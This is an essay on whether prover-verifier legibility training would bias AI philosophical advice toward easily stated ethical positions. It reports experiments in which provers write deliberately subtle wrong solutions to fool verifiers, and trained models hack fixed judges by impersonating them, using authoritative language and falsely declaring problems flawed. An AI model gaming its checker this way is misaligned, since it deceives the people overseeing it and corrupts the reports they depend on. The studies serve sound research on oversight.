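# Training AI to give legible arguments, and the bias toward philosophical positions that are easy to state

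## What legible reasoning is and why it matters for philosophical advice from AI

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a piece of reasoning and spot any errors in it. For example, a proof with every step written out is more legible than one that skips to the result. AI developers can train language models to reason more legibly. In one method, prover-verifier training, a model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker model tries to tell which are correct. Training rewards the first model for correct solutions that the weaker model accepts.

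That method needs an answer key, which philosophy doesn't have. If a developer trained a model to give legible arguments about ethics anyway, the model might come to favour views that are simple to state and defend over views that rest on judgment nobody can fully put into words. No single text sets out this worry in full, but parts of it appear in AI research, moral philosophy and psychology. Some of the same material supports the opposite view, that simple and openly argued positions often deserve to be preferred.

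How much this matters depends on how much people come to rely on such advice. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog treats skill at philosophy as one of the main reasons for handing important decisions to AI. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, develop AIs that answer important moral questions correctly. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay in a series on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend), discusses the idea that alignment is itself partly a philosophical problem. If so, a bias in how AIs do philosophy could also affect how they act.

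### Checking answers and judging arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer or a widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Ground truth here means a trusted record of the right answer, such as the answer key for arithmetic homework, against which anyone can score an output. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a certain chemical causes cancer or an open problem in mathematics, however hard. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. For example, logic alone can settle whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, but no calculation can settle which requirements a voting system ought to meet.

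Cooper and colleagues deal with the lack of known answers by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Say Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Nobody can mark her conclusion right or wrong, but people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on a fair amount about Bob's objections to it. If Bob brings up the trolley problem, where most people's reaction to sacrificing one person for several seems to depend on more than the consequences, his objection is central. If he points out that the theory has problems when the amounts of good are infinite, his objection is more marginal, and nearly irrelevant if Alice was only defending the theory for finite cases.

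On this basis the group collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts and rated them by hand on criteria that included how central the disputed point was, how well the critique attacked it, and how correct and clear the critique was. Emery Cooper rated almost all of them, so the ratings largely reflect one careful reader's judgment, and the group acknowledges that some subjectivity remains.

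Ratings like these would be useful to a developer. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) already uses a later version of the dataset, with 763 critiques of 287 positions, but only to test how closely a trained model's ratings match a human's. A developer could also use the same kind of score as a reward in training. Bentham's Bulldog proposes something close to this, in which human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical competence, developers modify the AIs to score higher, and the improved AIs then grade the next generation. The plan relies on the observation that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning and try not to mark an AI down for disagreeing with them. Even the organisers of the *AI Philosophy Competition*, who want to know whether AI is as good at philosophy as it now is at mathematics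 and coding, have to rely on a panel of philosophers reading essays.

### A promise to a dying friend

In a case from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, a dying friend entrusts you with his property, and you promise to pass it to a person he names. That person knows nothing about it. After the death you realise that somebody else would make somewhat better use of the property, and nobody will ever find out what you promised. Should you keep your word? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) covers the dispute over this case.

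A position is an answer to a philosophical question, as distinct from the arguments for it. "Keep the promise" is a position on this case, and a general theory offered in support of it is also a position. An act utilitarian believes that an act is right if it does at least as much good as any other act open to you, so in this case you should break the promise. Act utilitarianism is an articulable position, which means that a person can state it briefly and support it with reasons that fit on a page.

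Ross thought that breaking the promise would be outrageous, and his theory takes longer to state. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) lists several basic duties: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. He later folds merit and self-improvement into the duty to do good. He calls each a prima facie duty, meaning that it really counts for or against an act, but a weightier duty can override it. For example, the duty to help at a road accident overrides the duty to keep a trivial appointment. To find out what to do, you study the situation until you form a considered opinion about which duty weighs most, though Ross says this is never more than an opinion. He holds that no principle yields the answer, and compares the verdict to judging how beautiful a poem is on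 the whole, which nobody works out by logic from its particular beauties and defects.

This last step calls for tacit judgment, a capacity to judge cases that its possessor cannot fully express as rules or reasons. Ross can put most of his theory into words, listing the duties and defending each one, but he can't write down how to weigh them, and the weighing determines the answer in the deathbed case.

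Ross uses arithmetic to argue that one duty can't account for all the others. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B. Ross doubts that anyone really thinks one extra unit is enough to release you from the promise. The utilitarian replies that keeping promises also strengthens trust between people (a gain of x) and breaking them weakens it (a loss of y). The comparison is then between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise wins. Ross answers by increasing the good done for B to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is some small amount. After subtracting y for the damage to trust, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + x + z, which beats keeping it by z. The utilitarian must now say to break the promise, however small z is. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise.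 Nothing they do can affect anyone's trust, but Ross thinks the duty to keep the promise remains.

This does not settle the dispute in Ross's favour. His contemporary W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, described a poor man who is promised money in six months' time and becomes rich before it is due. Most people think the promise has lapsed. A utilitarian can explain why in a sentence, but Ross has to reinterpret the promise. Ross also wrote elsewhere that keeping a promise should bring some satisfaction to the person who received it, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep a promise to someone now dead. More flexible utilitarians can count breaking a promise as bad in itself and so reach the same verdict as Ross. John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is only "half a conception",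 because it gives people no means of rational discussion at the point where they need it. Ross defended his theory by arguing that fitting the facts matters more than being simple.

The example is useful whether or not Ross is right, because the two positions look so different in writing. A stranger can follow the derivation of the other position in seconds, while Ross's position ends in "having thought about it, I judge that the promise weighs more".

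### Short, easy to defend, easy to check, true

"Simpler", "clearer" and "better supported" are different claims about the utilitarian position, though they are easy to confuse. Any of them could be true even if the position is false.

Many short claims are false. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates rejects the definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one owes, because it would be wrong to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad since lending them. Philosophers have been proposing definitions, finding counterexamples and making repairs ever since, and *The Counterexample Game* (2026) tests whether language models can do this too. Logical positivism, a more recent example, held roughly that a claim about the world has meaning only if observation could confirm it. Serious philosophers believed this, but Bentham's Bulldog lists its falsity among the things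 that philosophers now plausibly know.

A position can also be easy to defend because nothing could count against it. One example is the hypothesis that the universe began five minutes ago, complete with fossils, memories and light from distant stars. Its defender can answer any evidence of an older universe by saying that the evidence also appeared five minutes ago, looking old. Bentham's Bulldog still thinks we plainly know that the universe is billions of years old.

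Many philosophers deny that anyone can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One text in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues purports to do so in three lines: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Anyone can check that the conclusion follows. But the second premise already commits you to the claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, so there was an "ought" from the start. Three raters gave a critique that makes this point between 0.95 and 1 out of 1 overall. A rival critique finds the "ought" in the first premise, which is wrong because that premise only reports a belief. The raters gave this critique full marks for clarity but almost nothing overall.

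A view can also be true without having the other properties. Ross thought it self-evident that making a promise gives the other person a moral claim on you. To readers who didn't find it self-evident, he wrote, "I certainly cannot prove it to them". He could only ask them to reflect again. If he was right, this truth has almost no argument behind it, and a grader who scores arguments would have little to reward.

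### The worry as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry looks like this:

1. Training for legible argument rewards what a checker accepts.
2. Philosophical positions differ in how good a case anyone can make for them in writing.
3. This difference does not match the difference in how likely the positions are to be true.
4. So the training shifts which positions the AI recommends, and the shift does not track the truth.

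If the model chooses which position to argue for, premises 1 and 2 are nearly enough to produce some kind of shift. A model that always argues an assigned side might just get better at arguing both sides. Premise 3 makes the shift objectionable. Being easy to argue for may well be some evidence that a position is true, and a position can fairly gain as much as that evidence warrants. Articulation bias is any further advantage that a position gets from being easy to state and defend.

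Prover-verifier experiments bear on premise 1, because they measure both what a checker comes to accept and how much the training reduces accuracy. The philosophical literature on tacit judgment bears on premise 2, and the story of Alice and Bob gives it some initial support. Cooper and colleagues remark that the objection about infinite amounts of good is easy to make very solid, whereas the objection from the trolley problem will always rest on an appeal to intuition. Yet they consider the trolley objection more central, so a checker who cared mostly about solidity would prefer the less important objection.

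Premise 3 seems to us the natural place to attack the argument. It is also the hardest premise to test, because a direct test would compare positions with ground truth, which conceptual questions lack.

We have to rely on indirect evidence instead. Psychologists have studied how having to give reasons affects people's judgments, in areas where those judgments can be checked against an independent standard. There are also opposing arguments that simplicity and open debate are guides to truth. If they are right, premise 3 is false or at least overstated. The conclusion is partly an empirical claim about language models, so studies of how models judge and write philosophical arguments are directly relevant.

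### Wei Dai on training for plausibility

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long worked on cryptography and AI safety, has given a related warning. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) asked why virtually nobody was working on making AI competent at philosophy. An interview with the research organisation Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

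The warning came in an online discussion, after another participant remarked, perhaps as a joke, that luckily we can train AIs to give answers that sound plausible to humans. Dai replied that we probably don't want to, because it would become even harder to tell whether the AI was any good at philosophy. Dai was not totally sure of this, being confused about what philosophical reasoning is. The opposing view was that there is no real alternative. On this view, imitating human philosophers, rewarding consistency and extrapolating from questions where people are confident all amount to optimising for how good an answer seems to somebody, and people do the same when they sort through their own ideas.

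Dai answered that people who start out philosophically confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. Dai gave analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy as examples. Optimising an AI directly for plausibility therefore gives little assurance that it will arrive at philosophical truth. Dai would prefer to train the AI in some other way, have an independent reason to think it competent, and reserve plausibility as a test for catching errors.

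An answer can be plausible without being legible, because it can sound right to a reader who can't check it. Training for legibility is meant to prevent this, so it partly addresses Dai's first complaint. It does much less to address the second, because a capable writer could lay out every step of several incompatible philosophies, and a reader who found no mistake in any of them would still have to choose among them.

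## How prover-verifier training works and what legibility cost in accuracy

Grade-school arithmetic is easier to check than philosophy because each problem has one right answer, so if two solutions reach different answers, at least one contains an error. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) relied on this when they developed prover-verifier training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted a strong model to write solutions that people could check, and they measured how much accuracy the model lost as a result.

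The strong model is the prover. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, scores each solution on how likely it is to be correct. This score is called the solution's convincingness, and a wrong solution can score high.

### Completeness and soundness

Legibility is hard to measure directly, so the team defined a stand-in, checkability, which combines two conditions. Completeness means the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means no prover of the same kind can produce an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts.

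Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution, and v(x, π(x)) the verifier's score for that solution, from 0 to 1. Completeness requires that π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every x. Soundness requires that, for every prover π′ from the same family of models, v(x, π′(x)) = 0 whenever π′(x) is incorrect.

A verifier must accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. It could meet either condition alone by accepting everything or rejecting everything, but meeting both is difficult. No real model does so perfectly, so in practice the team looked for a prover that is usually right, a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions, and a low success rate for attackers with limited training.

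The method needs an attacker for soundness, because a verifier that has seen only honest mistakes may accept a solution with an error designed to be hard to see. Kirchner and colleagues therefore had the prover play two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", assigned by an instruction in the prompt. The prover earns reward for convincing solutions in both roles, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

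### How a round of training goes

The team added about 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard collection of grade-school word problems and split the combined set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem.

Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions to a problem higher than incorrect ones. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes many solutions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write solutions like those that earned the most. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the next verifier's training data. Both models restart from their original state every round, so only the verifier's training data changes. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, explains that a trick that fooled one verifier no longer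 works on the next, so the prover has to find a different one.

The sneaky solutions became subtler as a result. In an early round, one solution about a student's three exams adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then makes several more blunders. In a later round, a solution about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet of wall divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that one error, so the flatmates buy four gallons of paint instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

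Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the prover can produce any solution and the verifier commits to its scoring first. In this version, the outcomes where neither side gains by changing its strategy are exactly those with completeness and soundness. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for real models, and the team's most successful reward differs from the one in the theorem.

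### A reward for being right and convincing

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, and the training program subtracts the batch's average from each score. A positive result means that a solution was more convincing than the prover's typical attempt at that problem. Call this centred score V′. Let c be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and let h be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. The signed relative convincingness reward is then:

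R = c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here is how it treats an invented batch of four solutions.

| Solution | Centred score V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the convincing correct solution earns the most. The correct solution in the third row earns less than the wrong but more convincing one in the second, unless the wrong solution scores more than 1 above the average, in which case its penalty grows past −1. The team deliberately chose this rule to put convincingness ahead of correctness when the two conflict.

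The team used the signed reward because the more obvious alternative worked worse. In that alternative, a correct solution in the helpful role earned its verifier score, and an incorrect one earned a fixed penalty lower than nearly every score. The helpful and sneaky roles quickly drifted into different writing styles, and even in later rounds a very small model could tell which role had written a solution. The team suspects that the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky style and so had little need to look for errors. With the signed reward, the styles also separated at first, but by the last round the small model did no better than chance.

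So even with an answer key, the best-performing version of the method sometimes penalizes a correct answer for being unconvincing. This partly supports the premise that the training rewards what a checker accepts. It isn't strong support for the whole worry, because the answer key still sets the sign of the reward, and over many batches a prover that is both correct and clear earns more reward than one that is only clear.

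### What the training cost

For comparison, the team trained the same prover for correctness alone, using a program that checked its final answers against the key. The prover became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

The main human test used 75 contractors, who gave 15,983 judgments. They had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. One sample task is to find the total weight of a container of animals. The solution reaches the right total, 260 pounds, but includes the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad" and then adds up the weights in a long, confusing chain. Contractors were instructed to overlook the language and judge the mathematics.

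The contractors judged the untrained prover's solutions reliably. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained hard for correctness as on less optimised ones. After the final round of checkability training, however, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and the prover had become considerably more accurate.

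According to OpenAI, training a prover to be checkable as well as correct improved its accuracy half as much as training it for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the published results at about 60% accuracy for the checkable prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. The legibility tax is this loss of about 20 percentage points from adding checkability to the training.

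There are reasons not to treat the 20-point loss in accuracy as typical. The correctness-only run continued until its text degenerated, and stopping earlier would have produced a less accurate but more legible prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this but knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover also shared all its parameters with the sneaky one, which the team thinks may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. Finally, the contractors had only 45 seconds per solution. A solution that baffled them might be clear to someone with ten minutes, which is closer to how people read philosophy.

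The outcome also depended on the verifier's size. Training went well when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable. The prover kept repeating passages like "Let us introduce some useful notations", and in one sample it turned a question about a father's age into a sum of dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's answers were good, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier never became more robust. The team can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. They also suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

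This matters for any attempt to use the method in philosophy, because somebody would have to choose the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues could detect a bad choice from accuracy and from the contractors' judgments, but a philosophy project would have no measure of accuracy.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In the 2024 experiment, the prover worked out the answer in the same text that the verifier read. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might have exaggerated the loss of accuracy from legibility training. They suggested letting one model find the answer without having to be legible and training a second model to turn the result into a readable proof.

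Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. A translator received the problem and the solver's working, and learned to rewrite the working so that a small verifier would accept it. The translator also had a sneaky counterpart, which saw the true answer and tried to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct, but the system no longer has to be correct on every problem. They reasoned that a model can realistically fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others.

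Kim and Lee tested the result on 1,024 grade-school problems. The untrained model solved 9.6% of them and the trained solver 57.0%. After translation, accuracy was 56.9%, so making the solutions checkable barely reduced it. They also ran ordinary prover-verifier training for comparison, and that prover solved only 22.3%.

The measured tax was nearly 35 points with the old method and a tenth of a point with the new one, but the first figure probably overstates the difference. In the new method, the solver worked out the problem in one text and the translator presented the solution in another, whereas the ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee say that this lack of scratch reasoning could have been another main cause of the tax. Their version of ordinary training also differed from the original in its models, learning algorithm, verifier training objective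 and prompts, and they stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. This partial replication found the same kind of loss but can't confirm its size. The models were small and already old by 2026 (a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as verifier).

The experiment is also weaker evidence about legibility, because no human judged the translations. Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and better structured, but one of their samples shows why this isn't enough. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver computes 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds, the translator writes that 42 books went out yesterday, computes 126 for today, and then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The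 sneaky translator writes the same two steps and gives 126. A reader comparing the two would find that the false answer follows more naturally from the steps shown.

Two other 2026 studies bear on whether accuracy and legibility have to conflict, though neither repeats the human test. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. Across 12 reasoning models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model came eleventh out of twelve for usefulness, but one of the next most accurate came first. These models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation is weak evidence about what would happen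 if a developer trained any one of them to be more legible.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did train for it. They started from a model whose reasoning had become less complete after training to shorten it. Further training recovered over half of the lost quality on a science test, as rated by another AI model, and the model's accuracy on two other benchmarks stayed the same or improved. The reward measures how much a piece of reasoning helps to predict the model's own output, compared with other reasoning the model might have written for the same prompt. Unlike a verifier's score, it needs neither an answer key nor a checker's approval, so in principle a developer could use it on philosophical questions. It would presumably not favour utilitarians over followers of Ross, since "I judge that the promise weighs more" predicts the verdict as well as any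 derivation does, but it would also do nothing to make the verdict correct.

These results suggest that much of the loss of accuracy in arithmetic came from requiring the same text to both solve the problem and be easy to check, so we should be slower to conclude that good reasoning is inherently hard to write down. But every right answer in arithmetic has a short proof, so there is always one for a translator to find. Ross and the utilitarians disagree about whether every right answer in ethics has a short justification too.

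### Training without an answer key

On a conceptual question, nobody can fill in c, the term that records whether a solution is correct. The two roles also disappear, because nobody can instruct a prover to be wrong, or reward it for being wrong, when nobody can mark its answer. Only the convincingness score remains. In the batch of four solutions above, the wrong solution that scored +0.5 would now rank second, above the correct one that scored −0.3.

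Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward of this kind and called it iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The prover was assigned no role, and its reward was the verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until it fooled the verifier so well that fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then labeled a balanced set of the prover's correct and incorrect solutions and trained the next verifier on them.

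The verifiers improved over the rounds. The collapse generally took longer to happen, and with some medium-sized verifiers it eventually did not happen within the full 8,000 training steps. But the solutions did not become detectably easier for people to judge. In a flawed pilot study, ten contractors were no more accurate on solutions from the third round than on those from the first. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

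This variant no longer used the answer key in the prover's reward, but the team still used it after every round to correct the verifier when it had accepted wrong solutions. A developer working on ethics would have no answer key for that step either. The human ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected could take its place, and they contain information about which objections work. But if a prover found a bad argument that the raters liked, the ratings would train the next verifier to score it highly too.

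Two later experiments never corrected the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics. Unlike Kim and Lee's baseline, the model could reason in private before writing its visible solution. The only reward for its answers came from a weaker judge that never changed.

Accuracy rose at first and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The judge scored about 67% when solving the problems itself, so a reward for convincing a weaker judge can teach real mathematics for a while, even beyond the judge's own level. After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model began to insert commentary impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. It also relied on shortcuts, used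 authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues also tried requiring solutions to consist of numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, even though numbered steps seem legible. Adding a second player, trained to criticise each solution before the judge decided, helped. With this critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and without a word limit it won almost every time by being verbose.

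Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers. In philosophy, the first part of such training might well produce better arguments, but nobody would know when to stop training.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern on grade-school problems with much smaller models. Across 12 pairings of a model with a fixed judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 57% before training to 91% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the most easily fooled judge, accuracy dropped to 2% and the judge accepted everything. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five percentage points, so the judge's reward explains why that model didn't improve. The smaller model showed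 no clear gain from the true answers either.

The wrong solutions that judges accepted in Wang's experiment mostly look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. Wang's strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly gives Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, which is some reason to expect expert philosophers to be better graders than novices.

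A simple defence is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the candidate's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, another 2026 study of judges without reference answers, reports that this cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions from 0.719 to 0.012. This works in arithmetic because a competent judge's own answer is usually right. A philosopher who commits to a verdict first and then rejects every argument for a different one would be just as hard to fool, but could not learn anything from the arguments.

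There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models were rewarded only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs, and their misaligned behaviour increased substantially. Clearer guidance and a better-designed reward improved both their behaviour and their persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or plausible-sounding arguments from sound ones when there is no objective truth to anchor its judgement.

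*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a careful human can do better than a fixed judge by asking questions. Suppose an AI presents a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who checks a requirement at random has at least a 2% chance of finding the problem, whatever the AI says in its defence. With enough random checks, the organiser can make the chance of accepting a bad schedule as small as they like.

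The theory is defined only for statements that are definitely true or false. Even if moral claims meet that condition, the guarantee depends on knowing how often a check would expose a false claim. Nobody knows how often a false moral theory would fail a test against a randomly chosen example, or even what the full list of examples would be.

### A wrong answer and a different position

The experiments measured a loss of accuracy, which is different from articulation bias. When a prover gives 126 as the number of library books, the answer key shows the mistake. The published accuracy figures include such mistakes but don't separate them by how easy the wrong answer was to defend.

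Suppose an AI recommended keeping the deathbed promise in 60 conversations out of 100 before it was trained to convince a checker, and in 30 out of 100 afterwards. The AI would favour a different position, but this couldn't be called a 30-point loss in accuracy, because the new advice might be better. Someone would still have to work out whether the training had uncovered good reasons or merely rewarded what was easy to write. The arithmetic experiments show that rewarding a model for being convincing can make its answers less accurate, but they don't show that it makes the model favour simple positions in particular.

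Kirchner and colleagues mention that the method might be extended to subjects without known answers by training on many subjects that have them and hoping that legible writing carries over. They trained on a single dataset, so they could not test this. If this worked, the developer would never have to reward a philosophical argument for being convincing, which would remove one source of the bias. The model might still carry over from mathematics the assumption that an answer shouldn't be given without a derivation.

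Separating the solver from the translator looks promising for a similar reason. The solver settles on a position before anybody rewards the writing, and the translator can't switch to one that is easier to defend. This would block the most direct way the training could change the advice. But the solver still needs a source for its philosophical views, and Kim and Lee's solver got its skill from an answer key. The translator's reward needs the key too, since a convincing translation earns a positive reward only if the solver was right.

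Kim and Lee's use of the word "faithful" is also a problem, because they call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. By this standard, 99.8% of the translations on their test problems were faithful. The translator is also prompted to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. This is fairly harmless in arithmetic, where any valid way of reaching the correct answer is acceptable.

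In ethics, it matters how the writer argues for an answer. A solver might weigh the dying friend's trust, the ignorance of the intended heir and the modest benefit to someone else, and conclude that you should keep the promise. A translator rewarded for acceptance might justify the same verdict with the rule that one must never break a promise. The translation would count as faithful because it keeps the answer. The advice would be sound in this case, but a reader who accepted the rule would wrongly apply it to the case of the trivial appointment and the road accident, where Ross thinks you should break your word and help.

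### Conclusions that resist a written proof

Kirchner and colleagues say their method suits only areas in which people can support conclusions in natural language. Face recognition is their example of an area that doesn't qualify, and it is also the philosopher Michael Polanyi's example of knowledge that people can't put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face at once but find it hard to explain how they know whose face it is.

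In such a case, a verifier with no other evidence can't be both sound and complete. Suppose Ross is right about the deathbed promise, and the honest support for his verdict ends with "having thought about it, I judge that the promise weighs more". If the verifier accepts this as sufficient, it must also accept a sneaky prover's "having thought about it, I judge that the promise weighs less", so soundness fails. If it rejects both, it rejects a correct solution, so completeness fails.

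Somebody can check whether a face was recognized correctly by asking the friend for his name. Over many faces, a verifier could learn whose verdicts to trust, even when they come without reasons. Ross's case allows no such check. To get the verifier's approval, a prover would have to offer more than a bare verdict, and the utilitarian already has a calculation to offer.

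## Philosophical judgment that cannot be fully put into reasons

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) use the nurses as an example of skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. A checker who accepted only warnings with written reasons would have rejected some correct ones.

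So at least in medicine, people can know something without being able to give their reasons. For Ross's verdict on the deathbed promise to count as knowledge in this way, the same would have to be true in ethics, where no later test can show whether a judgment was right.

### Not yet stated, too long to state, impossible to state

"There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*. You can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to tell anyone how you keep your balance. Polanyi's explanation is that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what they only rely on. When you recognise a friend, for example, you attend to the whole face and only rely on the eyes, the nose and the spacing between them. If you turn your full attention to one of these details, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

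This explains why people often have trouble reporting the cues behind their own judgments. It doesn't show that nobody could ever report them, and that difference matters for legibility training.

Some judgments that people cannot explain at first can be put into words later. Researchers went back to the nurses, questioned them closely about particular incidents, and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of these researchers and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and used the findings to build a training programme. Legibility training could be useful in such cases because it rewards a model for putting its judgments into words. Until someone has described the cues, though, a checker might prefer an argument based on the textbook signs in adults,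 which would sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion.

Other judgments would take far too long to write out. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Listing them at one line each would take well over a thousand pages, and nobody could check a move against the list during a game. A model rewarded for writing something acceptable would probably offer a short substitute, such as "bring your pieces out early". That advice is usually good, but it leaves out the exceptions, which are much of what the master knows.

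Finally, there may be judgments that no text could convey to a reader who lacked the capacity to make them. Separating the solver from the translator, as Kim and Lee did, wouldn't help here, because the translator would have nothing to translate, and the checker could only decide whether to trust whoever made the judgment.

### McDowell on kindness

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether moral judgment can be written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) recounts that Aristotle warned against expecting too much exactness in ethics. He thought moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that judging a particular case depends on perception. Moral particularists build on these remarks and deny that moral thought depends on principles, while generalists think that it does. Ross holds a position between the two,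 with principles about what counts for or against an act but none for the overall verdict.

The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, turned Aristotle's remarks into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so because she sees that it does. A reliable sensitivity of this sort is knowledge.
2. She has to be sensitive to more than feelings. Sometimes sparing one person's feelings would violate another person's rights, and she must be able to tell when the rights matter more. Kindness therefore needs fairness, and by the same reasoning it needs the other virtues too.
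3. No set of rules captures this sensitivity. However subtle the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes even their author as wrong, although the author hasn't had a change of mind.
4. So she knows how to act, and nobody can write down what she knows as a set of rules.

McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She can state her reason, which is that her friend needed her, but she can't supply a general ranking of concerns that made this fact stand out among the others. McDowell also denies that a virtuous person weighs every consideration. When courage requires her to stay, the situation "silences" the danger, so it doesn't count even as a weaker reason to leave. Ross, by contrast, thinks that an overridden duty still counts for something.

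The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which McDowell supports mostly by saying how implausible the alternative looks. He puts more effort into answering the objection that rational people are consistent, and that being consistent means following a rule somebody could formulate.

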